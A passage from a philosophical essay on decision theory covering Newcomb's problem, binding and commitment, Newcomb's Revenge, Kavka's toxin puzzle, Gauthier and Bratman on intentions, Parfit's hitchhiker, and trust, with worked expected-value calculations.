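He uses chess to illustrate the difference between a standard for judging decisions and a procedure for making them. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate and ignores rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out too early. A two-boxer could add that a player who sees a checkmate should break the rule of thumb to deliver it, and that Ruth should likewise break her habit of one-boxing on Wednesday. But Ruth's situation differs from the chess player's, because she probably finds an empty box if she is the kind of person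 who would take both, while a chess player doesn't start with fewer pieces for being willing to break the rule.

MacAskill's distinction shows that the causalist's position is consistent. It doesn't show that we should judge acts separately from the dispositions behind them, and some philosophers think we shouldn't. In the 1980s, David Gauthier developed a theory in which he judged acts by the dispositions behind them. He argued that rational people must act morally, and Parfit (2001) tried for a second time to refute that argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

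In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher points out problems with Gauthier's version and offers a repaired one. On his version, roughly, an agent should do what people with the most successful disposition would do. Fisher compares dispositions as of a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the visit to the Predictor, so the theory recommends one-boxing. Yudkowsky objected that the critical point would come too late if the Predictor had studied the world before the agent was born. Fisher's defenders can answer that the critical point comes before the first events in the story, whenever those are. But then it may come before the agent exists, when it is hard to see what disposition she could have had.

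Fisher doesn't think intuitions about particular cases give us a strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. This is a sensible approach, but people use the notion for more than one purpose. A theory about dispositions is useful for deciding whom to trust or what sort of person to raise a child to be. It is much less clear that we should be judging a person's disposition when we advise someone who is already standing in front of the boxes.

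### Blaming the inability to bind

Causalists can also say that the trouble lies with Ruth's abilities. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in 2004. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10 units.

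Accepting any one piece can't change whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many, whatever she does about the others, so she is always better off accepting it. She accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself, she could take only the first hundred pieces and have nearly the whole apple. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and that this is not a fault in the agents.

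Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle. It holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Being able to bind oneself means having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome a whole plan would have produced. Willpower isn't enough, because a strong-willed causalist who plans by following CDT will do exactly what she would have done anyway.

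The principle would excuse some odd behaviour. In a version of Death in Damascus that Reed Richter proposed in 1986, a man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from either. Nightfall is five hours away, and if he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he turns round. He dithers for four hours, tired and thirsty, and could have known in advance that he would. He would avoid the delay if he could bind himself to walk to one of the cities.

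Meacham shows that the Binding Principle helps evidentialists more than causalists. It also seems to excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem, because a causalist who binds herself before the examination gets the million. But if the Predictor made its forecast before Ruth was born, nothing she does can influence it, so as a causalist she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. In the cases where evidentialists end up poorer, they can bind themselves in time. An evidentialist betting on baseball, for example, could bind herself to bet on the Yankees before anyone tells her whether she will win. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore can't use the baseball case to answer the argument from one-boxers' wealth, and causalists still have to explain why they are poor when the prediction comes before birth.

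Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that letting Eve bind herself gives her more options, which makes it a different decision problem. Telling her that she would have been fine with those options only tells her how she would have done in another situation. He accepts the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding, but some theories can avoid Eve's bad result without binding.

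His example is *cohesive decision theory*. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Its value is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

where ic(w : S) is her initial credence in the possible world w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is how much she initially values that world. She finds the strategy with the highest value and does whatever it recommends in her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, but she doesn't need willpower and needn't have planned anything.

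One can read the supposition evidentially or causally. On the evidential reading, Ruth takes one box. On the causal reading, she should take one box if following the strategy could have influenced the forecast, but apparently not if the Predictor made the forecast before she was born.

One objection to Meacham's theory is that an agent should act on her current beliefs, not her initial ones. He replies that she does take account of what she has learned, because a strategy can specify different acts for different beliefs. A more worrying problem is that the theory could recommend starting a plan even when the agent has good reason to doubt that she will carry out the rest of it. For example, an alcoholic might enjoy the company at her local bar but expect that she would give in and drink if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends that she go.

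Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent could bind herself. But he thinks that an agent who has done so makes no decision on Wednesday, when she faces the boxes, and carries out her plan like an automaton. On his view, nobody can rationally decide at that point to take only one box, though a rational agent may still take only one.

### Being committed all along

Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that a causalist can rationally decide on one box. He thinks causalists go wrong by leaving the decision out of their causal model. They include the agent's act, the prediction and the money, but not the state of mind that produces the act. Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to feel that the complaint that Predictors reward irrationality was somewhat self-pitying.

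Eells assumed that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and Ruth's decision, and that the decision then causes her act. This assumption leads to the tickle defence and to taking both boxes. Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding on one box then costs her $1,000 and probably gets her $1,000,000, so CDT recommends it.

If you remove the decision from Spohn's causal diagram and keep only the act, the prediction and the money, you have to draw an arrow from the act back to the prediction. Spohn regards this arrow, which looks like backward causation, as a trace of the decision, the common cause you removed.

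Spohn compares this with a variant of the smoking lesion case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. In that case, he says, you shouldn't even have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like this variant, not like the usual story about a gene. He still counts himself a causalist because he doesn't advise anyone to act on evidence alone.

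Spohn's argument works only if Ruth decides before the prediction. If she decides on Sunday, it is as good as the argument for binding. But in Newcomb's problem she usually deliberates on Wednesday, after the Predictor has finished. Spohn suggests she may then discover that she was committed to one-boxing all along, much as most people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever thinking about it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

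It is weak. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. If Ruth is decided in that sense, she has nothing left to choose on Wednesday, and her case is hard to distinguish from one in which she bound herself. If she does reconsider, she wasn't decided, and Spohn's account doesn't apply to her. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different kind of model, which adds non-causal knowledge to a causal graph, and also concludes in favor of one-boxing.

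### Newcomb's Revenge

According to Schwarz, Spohn thinks we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing now, even if we have no reason to expect a Predictor. One possible argument for this is that everyone should want the disposition to one-box if it makes a difference only in Newcomb's problem and one-boxers do better there. Schwarz denies that it makes a difference only there, and gives a counterexample called Newcomb's Revenge.

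The boxes are the same, and so are your options. But this time a demon has tried to work out what you would do in the *original* problem. If she thinks you would one-box there, she leaves the opaque box empty. If she thinks you would two-box there, she puts in a million. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including people who would take one in the original, because leaving the $1,000 behind gains nothing. If the forecasts are always right, the payoffs are:

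| | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disposed to one-box in the original | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Disposed to two-box in the original | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let f be the share of your encounters that are with the original problem, with the rest being Newcomb's Revenge. The one-boxing disposition earns more on average if

1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − f) > 1,000f + 1,001,000(1 − f),

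which simplifies to f > 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.025%. The threshold is slightly above one half because one-boxers leave $1,000 behind in the original, while nobody leaves anything behind in Newcomb's Revenge. With 99% accuracy it is about 50.026%. So whether you should want to be a one-boxer depends almost entirely on which kind of demon is more common.

Schwarz thinks that neither is more far-fetched than the other and that we have no idea which we are more likely to meet. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that people often judge our character when deciding whether to trust us with money or power, and are more generous if they think we won't take advantage. The commenter thinks such situations resemble Newcomb's problem, while people who reward the opposite trait are rare. A reply suggests that this depends on treating people as though they cared only about money or pleasure,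 when they also care about their integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing.

The reader is probably right that being trustworthy benefits people more often than being untrustworthy does. But in many everyday cases of trust, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the choice has later consequences. Someone who betrays a friend may lose the friendship, and a causalist can count that loss as an effect of her act. Such cases support being trustworthy, but they don't show that leaving the $1,000 is beneficial when it has no later consequences.

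Another response is that Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the demon responds to the agent's choice in some other problem, while the original Predictor responds to her choice in the problem she is facing. Schwarz doesn't see why this makes it any less fair, since in both cases a demon gives a million to everyone it believes to have a certain disposition.

The cases differ, but whether the difference matters depends on one's decision theory. On FDT, supposing that Ruth's function gives a different output in the original problem changes what is in the box, but supposing a different output in Newcomb's Revenge does not. On CDT, she has no control over the contents in either case. A causalist therefore has no reason to accept a definition of fairness that counts one case as fair and the other as unfair.

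Schwarz also says that followers of FDT are one-boxers, and so do worse in Newcomb's Revenge. But suppose Ruth is sure that she will face each problem once, and that both demons work by modelling her decision function. If it outputs "one box" in the original, she gets $1,000,000 and then $1,000. If it outputs "both boxes", she gets $1,000 and then $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more in total. FDT should therefore recommend two-boxing in the original. A follower of FDT does worse because of Newcomb's Revenge only if she didn't expect it, and a causalist who binds herself on Sunday can make the same mistake.

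### Why a causalist would rewrite her own rule

If Ruth can change how she will make decisions, then under CDT she should commit to one-boxing only against Predictors that have not yet examined her. Suppose it is Sunday and she will play against two Predictors this week. The first examined her last Friday, and the second will examine her on Monday. She can influence only the second Predictor's forecast, so she should adopt a rule of taking one box from the second Predictor and both boxes from the first, even though the choices will look identical when she faces them.

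*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) shows how this can go wrong for a program that can modify itself. A blackmailer will make a demand only if he expects the program to pay, and he judges this from the program's original source code. The program considers committing itself to refuse all such demands. It reasons roughly as follows:

1. Another instance of the program faces the same decision about whether to commit.
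2. If that instance has decided against it, the blackmailer will expect payment and make his demand anyway.
3. Once he has made the demand, it is better to pay.
4. So it is better not to commit.

The program treats the other instance's decision as fixed, although both run the same reasoning. If it accounted for the fact that they will decide alike, it would conclude that committing prevents the demand. The paper concludes that programs approximating CDT wouldn't modify themselves into anything satisfactory, and that EDT has a similar problem.

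Yudkowsky and Soares think that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. In their view, a theory that implies people should stop using it as soon as possible deserves credit for revealing its own flaws, but is a poor candidate for the standard of rational choice. They report that Burgess and Joyce accept this implication and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time.

Meacham discusses the same requirement, using an idea of Skyrms's. Choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can ask whether a theory recommends itself. Sometimes it fails to do so because of the agent's poor memory rather than a flaw in the theory. For example, if you know that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten it by the time you can bet, you would rather have a rule of always betting on heads than a rule of betting according to your later beliefs.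 But even when an agent will keep her evidence and values and follow the theory she adopts, neither CDT nor EDT always recommends itself. CDT fails in the case of Satan's apple, and EDT fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

So evidentialists can't easily use this objection against causalists. It isn't decisive in the hands of FDT's followers either, since they would have good reason to abandon their theory in MacAskill's world, where people burn them at the stake. The stronger objection is that the rule a causalist would adopt treats two Predictors differently because of when they examined her. Someone who finds one-boxing sensible will find this arbitrary, but a causalist won't, because the date of the examination determines what she could influence.

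*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) compares CDT's advice with the best policy as judged before the prediction. That policy is to one-box, so by that measure CDT gives the wrong advice at the time of the choice. The paper considers whether a causalist could justify one-boxing by changing her beliefs about who she is. If something in the Predictor will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself and think that she might be it. This extends Neal's argument about conscious simulations to Predictors that may not run such simulations.

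Ruth could also close the gap by acting as she would have committed herself to act. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), this requires her to choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and to evaluate that rule without updating on what she observes. The second requirement makes no difference in the standard problem, because she sees nothing that bears on the prediction.

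### Giving everyone the same theory

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Arvid Sjölander scores each decision theory by the average utility people would get from following it. The score is meant for a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education.

In Newcomb's problem the score has two parts. With the usual amounts, it is

$1,000 × P(two-boxing) + $1,000,000 × P(the Predictor expects one-boxing),

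where both probabilities are what they would be if everyone followed the theory. Suppose that CDT makes everyone two-box and EDT makes everyone one-box. Let Δ be how much more likely the Predictor is to expect two-boxing if people follow CDT than if they follow EDT. Causalists gain $1,000 from the transparent box and lose $1,000,000Δ from the opaque one. So CDT has the higher score when Δ is less than 0.001.

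The size of Δ depends on what the Predictor looks at. If it uses only age, sex and schooling, and following a different theory changes none of these, Δ is 0. Teaching everyone EDT would then cost each person $1,000, because the Predictor would make the same forecasts as before. If it measures things that the theory can affect, such as eye movements or brain activity, Δ may be large. When the theory completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and following EDT yields $999,000 more.

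EDT's threshold for one-boxing is also a difference of 0.001, but it measures how much more likely the million is *given* that someone takes one box, whereas Sjölander measures how much more likely it would become if somebody *made* people follow EDT. Neal's statistical Predictors show that these two measures can differ greatly. A Predictor could be right about 77% of today's population and still have a Δ of 0, in which case evidentialists would take one box and the policy-maker would wish they had learned CDT.

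Sjölander's score assumes that people have correct beliefs about the population, and that two theories which recommend the same act lead to the same forecasts. It also allows a theory that randomizes to beat both CDT and EDT. More importantly, the score measures the effects of giving people a theory, so it evaluates dispositions causally. MacAskill could accept all these results and still say that Ruth should take both boxes on Wednesday. The score does test whether the policy-maker, or Ruth on Sunday, has any reason to encourage one-boxing, and by that test a Predictor's accuracy alone doesn't give them one.

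Evolution could also favour one decision theory over others without anyone choosing it. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT compete directly against other decision theories. Topper also finds that FDT performs well on several classical game theory problems, and argues that its potential advantage is robust.

A contest of this kind can show which dispositions would spread in a given environment, but the result depends on which problems the agents meet. Suppose the original problem made up 40% of encounters and Newcomb's Revenge the other 60%, with perfect forecasts in both. Agents with a fixed disposition to one-box in the original would average $400,600 per encounter, and those with a fixed disposition to two-box would average $601,000. If money determined how many descendants they had, the two-boxers would eventually outnumber the one-boxers.

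## Intentions that pay only if they are sincere

A Predictor rewards Ruth for what it expects her to do. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who rewards her for what she intends. He shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she intends at midnight tonight to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning. He will check whether she has the intention with a brain scanner, which she trusts completely. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. By ten in the morning she will know whether it is in her bank account, and she is free to change her mind.

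Ruth would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, but she can't get the money by planning to leave the vial alone, because then she doesn't intend to drink. Nor can she plan to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight, because she would still be planning not to drink. Kavka says that at most she would be intending to form an intention to drink.

The contract forbids her from using hypnosis, deliberately forgetting the terms, or creating outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink the toxin. The scanner also won't detect an intention to drink if she merely grits her teeth and mutters that she will.

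### Why she seems unable to win

The argument against Ruth has three premises:

1. She can intend to do only what she expects to do.
2. She is rational and knows it, so she expects to do only what she will have good enough reason to do.
3. Tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink, because the money will already be in her account or not, and she will have a good reason not to drink, which is the pain.
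4. So she expects not to drink, and she can't form the intention tonight.

Kavka emphasizes Ruth's reasons more than her expectations. He thinks that intentions rest on reasons for the act, much as beliefs rest on evidence. The prize gives Ruth a strong reason to intend to drink, but it no more helps her form that intention than a large reward would help her believe that the moon is made of cheese. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy (2009) therefore reconstructs the argument with a different premise, that nobody can intend to do something if she rightly believes she has no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.

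The first premise is too strong. Someone who has overslept all week can sincerely intend to get up at six tomorrow while doubting that she will. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that you can't intend to do what you are sure you won't do, and Ruth is sure she won't drink the toxin. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* discusses writers who explain the puzzle by linking intentions to beliefs about what one will do, or at least try to do. It argues that the ultimate explanation is instead a constraint on how people form intentions by deliberating. This seems right, because if Ruth knew that she would mistake the vial for her cough medicine tomorrow, she would expect to drink the toxin but still wouldn't intend to.

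The second premise doesn't apply to people who are irrational or misinformed. If Ruth wrongly believed that she would lose the million unless she drank, she could easily form the intention to drink. Kavka concludes that someone who has good reasons to intend something and none to do it must give up the rationality of the act, the rationality of the intention, or some part of her own rationality, such as Ruth's correct belief that she needn't drink.

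Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third premise. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) describes a popular account on which, in ordinary cases, people's reasons for intending to do something are reasons for doing it. Some philosophers think the support can run the other way in Ruth's case, so that having had good reason to form the intention gives her a reason to drink.

### Whether a good plan gives a reason to finish it

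In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier defends this view with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would both do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crops are ready next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, returning it would only make him worse off. If at each point he does whatever is best for him from then on, he won't return it. He knows this, so he can't sincerely promise to, and if he is a poor liar he will harvest alone.

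Gauthier thinks that this farmer misunderstands what he has reason to do. He holds that someone who wants their life to go as well as possible should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to return help can give a sincere assurance and so get his crops in.

Gauthier proposes a test for deciding whether to keep a commitment. When the time comes to act, you compare how well you expect your life to go if you keep the commitment with how well it would have gone if you had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good, you should keep it. Otherwise, you should do whatever is best for you now. Suppose you offer $100 for something that is worth that much to you, and then realize that the seller would have taken $50. By this test, you should still pay, because you are no worse off than if you had made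 no offer. But if you foolishly promised to meet someone when you needed the time to prepare for an important interview, you may break the promise if your absence would be only a minor inconvenience.

Ruth passes the test because a million dollars and a day's illness are better for her than neither, so Gauthier says she should drink. If the scanner had misread her and her account were empty, drinking would leave her worse off than if she had never formed the intention, so she would not have to drink.

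Gauthier also compares deciding to drink with being physically bound to drink. Suppose Ruth could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If that would convince the billionaire that she intended to drink, it would be worth a million dollars to her. Gauthier says it would surely be better still to decide to drink and then sleep in her own bed. His opponent can agree that deciding to drink would be best if she could do it, and still deny that drinking is rational.

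Threats fail the test. Suppose you and a neighbour share the upkeep of a lane, and you threaten to let it decay if he stops helping. If he stops anyway, you must either carry out the threat and lose the lane or maintain it alone. Maintaining it alone is better for you, and you would have done it if you had never made the threat. So you have no reason to carry out the threat, and if you know this, you can't make it sincerely. Gauthier, who had defended nuclear deterrence in earlier papers, admits that this result would be somewhat embarrassing for him.

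Levy considers a simpler defence of drinking, which is that Ruth made herself a promise when she formed the intention. He replies that the promise has no moral force, because she made it only to get rich. At most it serves her interests, and by the afternoon she serves them better by avoiding the pain. Levy also rejects Gauthier's argument, because it doesn't rule out rationally forming an intention to do something irrational.

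Parfit made the same point with a story about a desert island. You regularly threaten to explode a bomb, hoping to make me your slave. I can't hide my dispositions from you, so I protect my freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. It was a good idea to become a threat-ignorer, but it would be absurd to die over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later said that I should act on my disposition only if I still have reason to think that acquiring it made my life go better. Parfit then added to the story that the disposition had saved my life some time ago, so on Gauthier's revised view I should still refuse to hand over the coconut.

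Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to benefit me at the time I act on it. But then a farmer who has already received help, and can break his promise undetected, no longer has a reason to keep it. Ruth is in the same position. Being settled on drinking earned her a million dollars, but staying settled on it this afternoon gains her nothing. On the revised view she should drink, but under the added requirement that saves me from dying over a coconut, she should not.

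Parfit objects more generally that even if it would be better for us to accept Gauthier's view, that wouldn't make it true. Gauthier describes a way of deliberating that would win Ruth the million, but it is much less clear that he has given her a reason to drink once she has the money, apart from the fact that it was profitable to believe she would have such a reason.

### Resolution and regret

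In 1990, Edward McClennen defended a view close to Gauthier's. His *resolute* agent carries out a plan she had good reason to adopt, even if she wouldn't choose the remaining steps on their own merits. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans she will then want to finish. If Ruth is resolute, she drinks the toxin, but if she is sophisticated, she sees that she won't want to drink it and never forms the intention.

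In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Michael Bratman rejects both views. He thinks people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in as they go, which helps them organize their lives and coordinate with others. Such plans would be of little use if every passing preference overturned them. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman objects that resolution is too restrictive, because it can stop people from changing their choices when they come to rank their options differently. Sophistication, by contrast, can't explain why people should sometimes stick to an intention despite what they currently prefer.

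Bratman proposes asking whether you would later regret abandoning the plan. Suppose you decide to watch one episode of a television series and go to bed. When it ends, you would rather watch another. But tomorrow you will be glad if you stopped and sorry if you didn't, so you should stick to the plan. If Ruth drinks the toxin, however, she will wish that she hadn't, since she would have had the money anyway. If she doesn't drink it, she will have nothing to regret. So she has no reason to stick to her plan, and if she can see this tonight, she can't form the intention.

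This explains why it can be rational to keep a New Year's resolution but not to drink the toxin. However, the test covers only whether Ruth would regret drinking the toxin, given that the money has already arrived. Gauthier would ask whether she would regret the whole course of forming the intention and acting on it. She would not, because she would have become a millionaire in exchange for a day of illness. Two-boxers and one-boxers similarly disagree about which alternatives to compare, and neither test settles which comparison is right.

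### Rewarding an intention and rewarding a predicted act

Kavka's puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, but the billionaire pays Ruth for what she intends at midnight, whereas a Predictor would pay her for what it forecasts she will do in the afternoon. The table compares the two, assuming that the scanner and the Predictor make no mistakes.

| What happens | Paid by the billionaire | Paid by a Predictor |
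| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth intends to drink, and drinks | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ruth intends to drink, then changes her mind | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Ruth doesn't intend to drink, but drinks after all | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Ruth doesn't intend to drink, and doesn't | $0 | $0 |

If Ruth sincerely intends to drink but changes her mind at lunchtime, she keeps the billionaire's money and avoids the illness. A Predictor would have foreseen the change and paid her nothing. But she can't plan on this. If she knows at midnight that she will change her mind, she doesn't really intend to drink, and if she knows that she will drink on purpose, she already intends to. So when she correctly foresees whether she would change her mind, the billionaire and the Predictor pay her in the same cases.

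The arithmetic then matches too. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, works out what each option is worth when the scanner can make mistakes. In a simplified version, let r be the probability that it reads Ruth's intention correctly, M the prize and T the cost to her of a day's illness, and suppose that she does what she intends. Intending to drink is worth rM − T and not intending to is worth (1 − r)M, so intending is better when

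r > ½ + T/(2M).

If a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, the threshold is 0.5005, the same as for one-boxing. Even if it is as bad as losing $100,000, the threshold is only 0.55.

Wapner's example uses that $100,000 figure and a lie detector that catches 80% of lies and passes 90% of true statements. Honestly intending to drink is then worth $800,000, while falsely claiming to intend it is worth $200,000. Wapner still recommends lying, because he thinks a rational person can't form the intention. He compares the problem to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect a ball that has already left the club, but a golfer who knows she can't follow through won't be able to swing properly.

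Two differences from Newcomb's problem remain. Ruth hears about the offer before the scan, so her intention can cause the payment, and even a causalist wants her to have that intention. She also sees her bank balance before she has to drink. Kavka's character, remembering Newcomb's problem, hopes to find that earlier winners all drank the toxin, but nobody has received the offer before. Even a perfect record wouldn't have given an evidentialist a reason to drink, because once she knows whether she has the money, drinking is no further evidence about it.

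### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a related problem from Parfit, the person who detects your intention also benefits if you carry it out. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her once you get there. She can't make you pay, but she is very good at telling whether people are lying. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000 and the driver's accuracy at 99%, and they treat dying as equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

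Suppose that you know what you would do on arrival, so that you can honestly promise to pay only if you would pay. If the driver believes you, she takes you, and otherwise she leaves you behind. The two dispositions are then worth

disposed to pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

disposed not to pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

so being disposed to pay is better by $979,010. If the driver's accuracy is R, it is better whenever

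−1,000R − 1,000,000(1 − R) > −1,000,000R,

which simplifies to R > 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. A driver only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is a little lower than the 0.5005 for one-boxing because you pay the fare only if she takes you, while a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 even if the opaque box is empty.

Under CDT, you should not pay once you reach the city, because paying can no longer do you any good. The same is true under EDT, because you already know that you are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect followers of both theories who are clever enough to foresee this choice to die in the desert. Someone less clever might sincerely promise to pay, get a ride, and only then realize that she has no reason to pay. The driver, like the billionaire, rewards sincerity, which guarantees payment only from people who can correctly predict what they will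 do.

Under FDT, you should pay for the same reason that you should leave the $1,000 when you can see that the other box is full. Many people agree that the hitchhiker should pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be because refusing would betray someone who saved your life. The calculation counts only money and survival, and it is hard to imagine caring about nothing else once you are in the city.

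### People whose dispositions others can partly read

Gauthier called real people translucent, because others can sometimes but not always tell what they intend. Parfit had objected that it would be best for people to seem trustworthy but break their promises whenever that benefited them. Gauthier replied that others would detect this insincerity too often for it to work, so people do better by really being trustworthy.

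Whether he is right depends on how readable people are and on what is at stake. Let V be what you gain when someone trusts you, and c what it costs you to keep your word afterwards. Let a be the probability that others trust you if you are trustworthy, and b the probability that they trust you if you aren't. Trustworthiness is worth a(V − c) and untrustworthiness is worth bV, so trustworthiness is better when

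b/a < 1 − c/V.

For the hitchhiker, c/V is only 0.001, so the driver needs hardly any skill. Most bargains are less one-sided. If a neighbour's help with your harvest is worth $1,500 to you and returning it costs you $1,000, trustworthiness is better for you only if b is less than a third of a. For example, if your neighbours trust 90% of trustworthy people, they must trust fewer than 30% of cheats.

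Wapner puts the accuracy of current lie detection methods, from polygraphs to brain imaging, at between 70% and 80%. If people could read each other that well, trustworthiness would be advantageous only if the benefit of being trusted were at least 1.75 times the loss from keeping one's word at 70% accuracy, or 1.33 times at 80%. Many bargains meet this standard, so Gauthier's claim is plausible for many of them. But Parfit's point about timing still applies. These figures support being trustworthy while others are deciding whether to deal with you, and a selfish person would do better still if she could lose the disposition afterwards.

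### Everyday trust

The reader of Schwarz's blog who used everyday trust to answer Newcomb's Revenge says Soares claimed in 2014 that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere. The hitchhiker problem is a better model for this claim than the box problem. People lend us things, tell us secrets and hire us partly because of what they think we will do, and they have already taken the risk by the time we have to do our part.

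An everyday case has the hitchhiker's structure only if two further conditions hold. The first is that keeping your word must leave you worse off even in the long run. Most cases fail this condition. If you betray a friend, for example, you lose the friendship, so keeping your word can be in your interest. To get a clear example, Gauthier had to have his farmer move to Florida, where breaking his word would not hurt him later.

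The other condition is that the person trusting you responds to what you will do this time. A landlord who checks references learns how a tenant treated previous landlords. A selfish tenant who always paid her rent to protect her references will pass this check, even if she plans to leave the country owing three months' rent. Her plan can't affect the references, so deciding to pay instead wouldn't help her get the flat. A landlord who invites her in for a chat and watches her face is more like the driver.

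Soares is right that the structure occurs in ordinary life, though not everywhere. People judge each other's sincerity face to face, and they sometimes have a chance to cheat without consequences.

### Changing what the agent cares about

Schwarz accepts that agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins have an apparent advantage, and that similar situations come up often enough to matter for evolution. But he thinks agents can get this advantage without giving up CDT if they have different desires. He imagines Twinky, who plays the prisoner's dilemma with her clone. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causalist confesses. But suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so she wants to minimize their total. If the clone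 stays silent, Twinky's silence makes the total two years instead of ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever Twinky does. Staying silent is therefore never worse for her, and CDT can recommend it.

The same approach works in the desert. Suppose you would rather lose $5,000 than break your word. When you reach the city, paying costs you $1,000 and not paying costs you the equivalent of $5,000, so CDT tells you to pay. You can foresee this in the desert, so you can make a sincere promise, and your expected outcome is −$10,990, the same as for a follower of FDT.

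Concern for the driver is less effective than honesty because paying only moves $1,000 from you to her, so you would have to value her money more than your own. Concern for others works better when keeping your word benefits them more than it costs you. If returning your neighbour's help costs you $1,000 and is worth $1,500 to him, you will return it as long as you value a dollar for him more than two thirds as much as a dollar for yourself.

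Pride can make threats credible, as honesty does for promises. Schwarz describes a man who would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than give in to her. If she knows this about him, she has no reason to blackmail him, and CDT is enough to justify his refusal. Gauthier's test, by contrast, makes sincere assurances possible but rules out most threats.

An honest causalist and a selfish follower of FDT sometimes behave differently. If a driver picks up everyone she meets, without considering whether they will pay, the selfish follower of FDT has no reason to keep a promise to pay her. The honest causalist pays anyway and is $1,000 poorer. Schwarz concedes that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But he says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in such a world, he would build a causalist who cares what happens to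 others.

That is reasonable advice for someone designing an agent or bringing up a child, but it is less useful to a selfish person who is already in the desert. She has a good reason to want to be honest, but she can't start caring about honesty just because it would save her life, any more than Ruth can form an intention just because someone will pay for it. And if she does care about honesty, she is no longer the selfish agent the theories disagree about. Schwarz's answer shows that we don't need FDT to explain why trustworthy people do well, but it leaves open which theory gives the right advice to people who care only about themselves.

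It also doesn't help with Newcomb's problem itself, because Ruth hasn't promised the Predictor anything and hurts nobody by taking both boxes. Schwarz accepts that his caring causalist would still two-box, and says such situations practically never arise.

The toxin puzzle doesn't involve anyone else's interests either, but Ruth could win if she cared enough about keeping her own resolutions. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, but says the person in his story isn't one of them. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests a method that more people might manage, which the psychiatrist George Ainslie called "private side bets". Ruth could stake her confidence in her future resolutions on whether she drinks. If losing that confidence would be worse for her than a day's illness, she has an ordinary causal reason to drink,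 so she can intend to. The contract rules out bets with other people, but not with herself. The bet will work only if she believes at midnight that she would lose that confidence by not drinking, and she may suspect that she would forgive herself for breaking one resolution that had already made her rich.

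## Keeping to a disposition when the outcome is already visible

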